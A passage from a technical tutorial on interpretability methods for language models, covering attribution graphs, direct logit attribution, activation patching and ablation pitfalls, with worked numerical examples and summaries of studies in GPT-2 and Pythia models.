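A graph describes the replacement model, which may compute the same output as the original model in a different way. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues change features in the original model and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. They often set a feature to the negative of its normal activation, because setting it to zero has too little effect.

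Researchers tested the attribution graph for the sum 36 + 59 by suppressing the features for a first number ending in 6. Features for the last digit of the sum weakened, while those for its approximate size barely changed, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. This supports the graph's account that the model calculates the last digit and the approximate size separately.

Some successful tests of this kind are uninformative. The researchers keep attention frozen during the tests and hold the MLP outputs at preset values over a range of layers, so a direct edge is almost certain to pass because the test repeats the linear calculation that produced it. They acknowledge this and treat the later effects as the real test. If the graph has A activating B and B activating C, suppressing A will almost automatically weaken B, but C weakening too would be informative. Even then, the test cannot reveal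 effects that the graph missed because of frozen attention, since the test freezes attention too.

Two broader tests used 20 prompts. In the first, the researchers ablated every feature in turn, and influence over all routes, direct and indirect, predicted the change in the output better than direct edges alone. In the second, influence and ablation effects between pairs of features had a rank correlation of 0.72.

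They also made the same changes in the replacement model and the original model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they matched much less closely after further layers. Long paths in a graph therefore need more checking than short ones.

### Passing credit back from DLA scores

Chen and colleagues proposed another approach, UNPACK, in May 2026. It extends DLA without gradients or a trained replacement. It divides each component's DLA score among the earlier components that shaped its output, then divides their shares in the same way until all the credit reaches the token embeddings.

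For an attention head, the method splits the credit equally among the query, key and value inputs. An earlier component's share of the credit for each input depends on how much it contributed to that input. For an MLP layer, the method passes the credit through the individual neurons.

Attribution graphs that freeze attention leave a gap, which a method can fill by also following effects through queries and keys. In GPT-2 small, this method assigned the most credit to the token for the recipient's name on 97 of 100 prompts of the Mary and John type, compared with 21 when it followed only the keys. The higher figure comes from the best of six versions of the method, but that version also ranked the recipient's name first on every prompt in four larger Pythia models.

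Chen and colleagues also started the trace from individual heads to see whether it would find the connections that Wang and colleagues had established by path patching:

| Receiving head | Earlier head | Input | Found | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | S-inhibition | Query | 100% | 1 |
| S-inhibition | Duplicate-token | Value | 95% | 1 |
| S-inhibition | Induction | Value | 96% | 2 |
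| Induction | Previous-token | Key | 98% | 3 |

The ranks compare attention heads only, and each row uses the input that Wang and colleagues had already identified. With all three inputs combined, the median ranks were still between 2 and 4. The search would be harder if the list were not restricted to heads, because MLP layers and early heads get large scores just from being on so many routes.

The comparison between UNPACK and other methods is mostly theoretical. UNPACK follows influence through later components, which DLA does not, and it needs one forward pass instead of separate runs for each connection. Chen and colleagues did not measure whether its scores predict ablation effects better than DLA scores do. However, they removed components from the inputs of later layers in five Pythia models and compared the damage with a simpler score for how strongly each component affects those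 layers. Within layers, the average rank correlations were 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLP layers. This supports parts of the method, but not the full chain of divisions. The researchers also chose components spread across the range of scores, which tends to raise a correlation.

A component's credit can differ from its effect even when the trace is right. Suppose the toy driver supplies the later head's entire query signal and nothing to its keys or values. UNPACK would credit the driver with 1 of the head's 3 points, although removing the driver would eliminate all 3. Chen and colleagues accept that the method describes what the model computed in one run, not what it would compute after a change.

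### Why these estimates still need interventions

Like DLA, these methods use a simplified version of the model's later layers. Their calculations can be correct for that version even when the real model behaves differently, so establishing what a component does requires intervening on the real model.

Nanda recommends using the fast estimate to find the highest-scoring components and then patching them. This removes false positives, but it would miss a component with an estimated effect of 0.12 and a true effect of 2.17. Also patching a random sample of low-scoring components would show how often the estimate misses important ones.

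## How to test a hypothesis that attribution suggests

Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", whose logit is 3 higher than that of "Rome". A head in layer 20 of 24 attends to "France" and has a DLA score of 2 for Paris over Rome. A natural hypothesis is that this head uses information about the country to promote its capital, and is responsible for most of the model's preference. The score shows only that the head's output directly favored Paris over Rome on this prompt. The rest of the hypothesis implies predictions that experiments could contradict, and a researcher should write these down before running the experiments.

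### One head, step by step

The easiest test is to compute the head's score on prompts with other answers. If the head's output depends on the country in the prompt, its score for Paris over Rome should become negative on "The capital of Italy is". If the score stays near 2 for every country, the head has a constant bias toward Paris, much as L0H2 in GELU-4L has one toward "bottom" over "top".

The next test changes the head's input. A researcher can replace the vector that the head copies from the position of "France" with the one from "Italy", keeping the attention weights fixed. If the score falls from 2 to about −2, the head gets the country from that position. Changing the queries or keys instead shows whether the country also affects where the head attends. Both tests measure only what the head writes, so a head whose output is later erased can pass them.

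The third test is to ablate the head's output, for example by replacing it with its average over many countries. Suppose this average contributes 0 to the preference for Paris over Rome, and the replacement lowers the model's preference from 3 to only 2.5. The head's total effect is then 0.5, although its direct contribution was 2.

To find the other 1.5 points, the researcher repeats the ablation and controls which parts of the model can respond:

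| What can respond to the ablation | Paris over Rome |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 |
| Later components, with the normalization scale fixed | 2.4 |
| Later components and the normalization scale | 2.5 |

If the later layers and the final normalization are all held fixed, removing the component must lower the logit difference by exactly its DLA score, so this run only checks the code. Letting only the normalization change would give a more realistic direct effect.

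Later components restore 1.4 points, which appear as changes in their DLA scores. Suppose an MLP layer's score rises from −0.6 to −0.1, and the score of a head in layer 22 rises from 0.1 to 1.0. The MLP layer was already lowering the preference for Paris and now lowers it less, which is consistent with erasure. The layer-22 head contributed almost nothing toward Paris before and now replaces much of the missing head's contribution, so it is probably a backup. Holding the layer-22 head at its original output during the ablation should remove the 0.9 points it added and leave a preference of 1.5.

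A further check is to ablate the suspected backup together with the first head. With the scale fixed, the first head's total effect is 0.6 and the backup's is 0.1. If nothing else responds, ablating both lowers the result by 1.6 points, 0.9 more than the sum of the separate effects. Such an excess can have other causes, because components often interact. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, restored 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring MLP layers of GPT-2 XL together and found peak effects 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. The excess is better evidence of backup when ablating the first head also raises the second head's own score.

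Finally, the researcher repeats the main tests on prompts that were not used to choose the head, with new countries and new wording. The comparison heads should be in the same layers and have equally large direct attributions to the answer, because otherwise a large effect may only reproduce the attribution score used to select the head.

### Reading the direct and total effects together

The possible results fall into a few patterns. What counts as "high" should depend on how much the effects of comparable heads vary.

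| Direct effect | Total effect | Possible readings | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High, same sign | The head writes toward the answer, and later layers do not make up for its loss | Change the answer, and compare with heads that write equally strongly |
| High | Low | Later components erase the output or replace it, or the normalization rescales the rest | Hold later components fixed one at a time, then ablate suspected backups jointly |
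| Low | High | Later components use the output, or the ablation has disrupted them | Patch the paths to individual later components, and try another kind of ablation |
| Low | Low | The head does not matter here, another head does the same job, or its indirect effects cancel | Restore its output in a corrupted run, and ablate it jointly with similar heads |
| High | Opposite sign | The head also passes on information that favours the wrong answer, or repair overshoots | Patch the paths to later components, and check which ones change |

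When a head's direct effect is low and its total effect is high, path patching may show that the head changes a later head, and that the later head changes the answer. These results don't establish that the first head changes the answer through the second, as the example of the hiker and the boulder shows. Mueller explains that dependence is reliably transitive only under restrictive conditions, one of which is that all influence passes through the middle component. The whole residual stream at a layer may meet this condition, but a single head rarely does. A researcher therefore has to test the complete route by changing the first head, passing only that change through the second, and measuring the answer.

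### Necessity and sufficiency

Patching can go in either direction between two prompts. Here, "The capital of France is" is the original prompt and "The capital of Italy is" is the corrupted one. Inserting the head's output from the corrupted run into the original run tests whether its original output is necessary for the preference for Paris. Inserting its original output into the corrupted run tests whether that output is sufficient to restore that preference. *How to use and interpret activation patching* calls the first direction noising and the second denoising, and warns that neither result implies the other.

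Two small circuits show why. In each, heads A and B both send a signal to a later neuron, which can add 3 points to the preference for the right answer. In the AND circuit the neuron needs both signals, and in the OR circuit it needs at least one. Both signals are present in the original run and absent in the corrupted run. The table gives the preference after each intervention:

| Intervention | AND circuit | OR circuit |
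|---|---|---|
| Corrupt A in the original run | 0 | 3 |
| Corrupt B in the original run | 0 | 3 |
| Corrupt both | 0 | 0 |
| Restore A in the corrupted run | 0 | 3 |
| Restore B in the corrupted run | 0 | 3 |
| Restore both | 3 | 3 |

A researcher who only restored single heads would miss both heads in the AND circuit, because neither is sufficient alone. Corrupting single heads would find them, since each is necessary, but would miss both heads in the OR circuit, where either head is sufficient alone.

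*How to use and interpret activation patching* compares backup heads to an OR circuit. The comparison is loose because a backup head may write almost nothing in the original run. Restoring that output in a corrupted run would insert almost nothing, so neither direction of single-head patching would reveal the backup.

A successful restoration also gives little evidence about earlier parts of the model. In an invented example from the same guide, an early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that detects the combination promotes "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings "Prize" back, because its restored value already reflects the early head's output. Restoring the head alone fails, because the neuron also depends on the embedding of "Peace". Corrupting the head, the neuron or either word's embedding stops the model from predicting "Prize", so corruption finds the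 whole circuit, while restoration finds only a cross-section of it.

Both kinds of result depend on the pair of prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a component as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Restoring a value is a weaker test, because everything else still runs on the corrupted prompt. Both capital prompts ask for a capital, so whatever the model uses to recognise the question is already active in the corrupted run.

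*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticises papers that patch a set of components, observe a change in behaviour, and call the set "the" mechanism. Such an experiment shows that the set can control the behaviour, but other sets might control it equally well. Testing both directions helps, but it can't show that a mechanism is the only one.

### Choosing the corrupted prompt

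Patching finds only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts, as with the prompts about Merkel and Biden. Replacing France with Italy finds components that respond to the country, while replacing "capital" with "currency" finds those that respond to the question.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends small changes when searching for components, because these narrow down what each component tracks. To confirm a complete circuit, it recommends a wide range of prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to process. The researcher then corrupts all components outside the circuit and checks that the behaviour persists.

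Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its key words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in similar words, such as "Colosseum" for "Eiffel Tower". When they restored groups of MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise but barely with word swaps. The peak was two to five times as high with noise.

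Zhang and Nanda also found signs that noise disrupts the model in ways that go beyond removing the relevant information. On ordinary prompts about Mary and John, the name movers in GPT-2 small gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. Swapping a name kept this pattern but exchanged the names, while noise left weights of 0.26 and 0.21 on the two names. Restoring the S-inhibition heads, which normally direct the name movers, recovered the entire logit difference after a swap but only about half of it after noise. They call this evidence tentative, but it is a good reason to prefer word swaps when a suitable word exists.

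The position of the change also affects what patching finds. Patching missed most of the name movers when the second mention of the repeated name was changed, but almost every version of the method found all three when the two names in the first clause were changed instead.

### Choosing the output metric

Measuring changes in probability can miss components that oppose the answer. In the corrupted runs with word swaps, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03. Restoring head 11.10, one of the negative name movers, lowered it by 0.022. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as negative only if the drop was at least 0.027, so a head could qualify only by bringing the probability almost to zero. The logit difference has no such lower bound, and they detected the head when they used it instead.

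Equal contributions to a logit can also change probability by different amounts. If the other logits stay the same, adding 2 points to a token's logit raises its probability from 50% to 88%, but from 0.2% to only 1.5%. Accuracy is an even coarser measure because it changes only when the top answer does.

The logit difference can also be misleading, because it can show recovery when a patch has only damaged the model, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* describes. Suppose the logit for Paris minus the logit for Rome is −3 in the corrupted run and 3 in the original run. A patch that breaks the model and makes both cities equally likely moves the difference from −3 to 0. On the usual scale, where 0 is the corrupted run and 1 the original, this counts as a recovery of 0.5, although the patch restored nothing. Checking the logits or probabilities of Paris and Rome separately would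 reveal the problem.

The metric can be a quantity inside the model instead of an output. To study what directs a name mover, for example, a researcher can measure its attention to the right name. Mueller similarly studied a learned feature in Pythia-70M that promotes the next item in a sequence. A previous circuit, traced from the model's output, had included this feature but no inputs to it. Using the feature's own activation as the metric, Mueller found earlier features that detect particular numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. Such a search can explain how an intermediate result arises, but it also picks up features that matter little to the final answer, such as some here that respond to numbers in citations.

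### Checking the ablation itself

An ablation is uninformative if the code removes the wrong vector. In GPT-2 small, each attention layer concatenates the results of its 12 heads into 768 numbers, 64 per head, and multiplies them by the output matrix. Removing a head means setting its 64 numbers to zero before this multiplication, because setting 64 numbers to zero afterwards removes part of the combined output of all 12 heads.

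Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found the second version in existing code and compared it with the correct one. In the test task, the model reads four random words, then the first three again, and should continue with the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the two versions were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.057), and the two versions shared none of their five most important heads.

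Direct logit attribution (DLA) gives a quick check for whether an ablation has zeroed a slice of the layer's mixed output instead of the head's own output. With the normalization scale fixed, zeroing the head correctly must lower the layer's DLA score by exactly the head's own score, while zeroing a slice of the mixed output will generally change the layer's score by some other amount.

Using the correct version, Huang chose five heads on 100 examples and tested them on 100 others. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of five heads had as large an average effect, nor did any of 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers. The ranking of all 144 heads was also nearly the same on both halves of the data.

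The results did not support the claim that the heads matter specifically for copying. Huang subtracted each head's effect on addition problems from its effect on copying. The average difference was 0.139 nats, but about 8% of random sets of heads had a difference at least as large. In a larger run that Huang had committed to in advance, the difference fell to 0.056 nats, and about 27% of random sets matched or exceeded it. The chosen heads did pass this test in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model.

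Addition is a weak comparison here because GPT-2 small got every problem wrong, so there was no working skill for an ablation to damage. The list of heads also gives reason for doubt, since four of the five are in the first two layers, where setting an output to zero can disrupt everything that follows. The list also omits heads 5.5 and 6.9, which Wang and colleagues had identified as induction heads in this model, even though induction heads copy repeated patterns. Huang makes no claim about what the five heads compute, and did not repeat the test with mean or resample ablation.

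### States that no prompt produces

Even a correct ablation can put the model in a state that no prompt would produce. Replacing an output with zeros does this, and inserting the real output from the prompt about Italy also creates an unusual mixture, because the rest of the residual stream still represents France. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many common interventions push activations outside their natural range. This is harmless if the shift doesn't affect later layers, but the result is misleading if the shift triggers computation that the model never uses on real prompts.

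The risk is greater when researchers patch a single direction inside a component to find where it stores a fact. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the problem using a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so only the third passes x to the output.

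Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in values from a run on 5, but only along the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The third unit still holds 1, even though the patch seems to have replaced the signal. The output changed because the patch used variation in the first unit, which has no effect on the output, to activate the second unit, which is normally zero.

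Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. Patching the entire MLP layer 8 from a prompt with the two names in the opposite order slightly increased the model's preference for the correct name. Patching one learned direction in the same layer reduced the preference by 46.7%, but the reduction shrank to 13.5% when they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero. A direction in the residual stream after layer 8 passed a similar check, as its effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

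Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that these cases are ordinary facts about how networks represent information. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because patching the direction in layer 8 flipped only 4.2% of the model's answers. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in the original paper that a partial shift from one component can matter, because several components often share a signal.

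Wu and colleagues also argue that the check would reject the direction that carries the signal. In the copying network, removing the ignored part of the third unit's direction leaves a shorter vector, and patching along it gives 1.8 instead of 5. The output is lower only because the vector is shorter. If we rescale it to length 1, as patching a whole direction requires, the output is 5, but the same calculation also gives 5 for the misleading direction. The check therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling. Comparing the patch with one of the whole component, as in GPT-2, is a useful extra test, although a mismatch could also mean that the component holds two real signals that normally cancel.

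In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden routes in four language models to measure how easily patching can find them. The routes were inactive on all the test prompts. When the researchers trained a search for directions that control the choice between "he" and "she", 81 to 100% of its successes relied mainly on planted routes that activated individual neurons abnormally. The distance between the patched activation and natural ones did not distinguish these successes from the others.

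A better test was to restrict later neurons to their range on natural prompts with the same answer, then check how much of the effect remained. This worked well when a planted route pushed single neurons out of range, but was unreliable when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination of their values was unnatural.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons leaving their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for one kind of search on a grammar task, but that search deliberately excluded the direction that carries the information. Ordinary patching therefore seems to rarely rely on hidden routes, although the test could have missed routes that keep every neuron within its range.

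### What it means for a compensated head to be important

Even perfect experiments can leave people disagreeing about what counts as a cause. Suppose a head adds 2 points to the logit margin for Paris and everything else adds −1, so the model answers Paris by 1 point. If someone removes the head, a backup that had contributed nothing supplies the same 2 points, and the logits and the answer stay the same. The head contributes 2 points in the intact run even though the model's dependence on it, measured by removing it, is 0.

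Dependence matches an old idea of causation. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) defines A as a "but-for" cause of B if both happened and B would not have happened without A. This is the relevant meaning for someone who wants to remove a behaviour, since deleting this head would achieve nothing. It also gives no credit for output that later layers erase.

The argument for contribution is that the backup did nothing in the run being explained. Philosophers define "actual causes" partly to handle such cases, and Joseph Halpern's modified definition is one example. Its main idea is to hold some other variables fixed as "witnesses" while changing the suspected cause (*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, 2026). The witnesses must keep the values they actually had (*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions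 under Structured Causal Inputs*, 2026).

In the example, the backup's actual output was 0. If we hold that output at 0 and remove the first head, Paris falls 1 point behind Rome. The head is therefore an actual cause of the answer, and the backup is not. This test is the earlier direct-effect calculation, with later components as the witnesses and the model's choice of city as the outcome.

The definition of actual causation is less convincing when a later component erases what the head wrote. Suppose the head writes 2 points, an MLP layer removes all 2, and other components contribute 1. If we remove the head but hold the MLP layer at −2, Paris again ends up 1 point behind. The head would therefore count as an actual cause of the answer, even though none of its contribution remained in the logits. Actual causation supports the contribution reading when there is a backup, but we still need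 to check for erasure.

When an outcome is overdetermined, meaning that more than one cause is sufficient for it, those causes need to be tested jointly, whether or not the definition of a cause requires the others to be held fixed. Suppose two arsonists each drop a match and either match is enough to start the fire. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* counts each arsonist as an actual cause. But if the other match must still be dropped, removing one match doesn't prevent the fire, so only removing both changes the outcome.

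Mueller suggests that what a researcher needs to find depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to edit or prune a model may need only the components that measurably change its output. Predicting how the model will behave on new inputs also requires knowing some of the intermediate steps. Even for pruning, testing one head at a time can fail. In the example, the head and its backup each have a total effect of 0, so a researcher might delete both as unimportant, and the model would then answer Rome.
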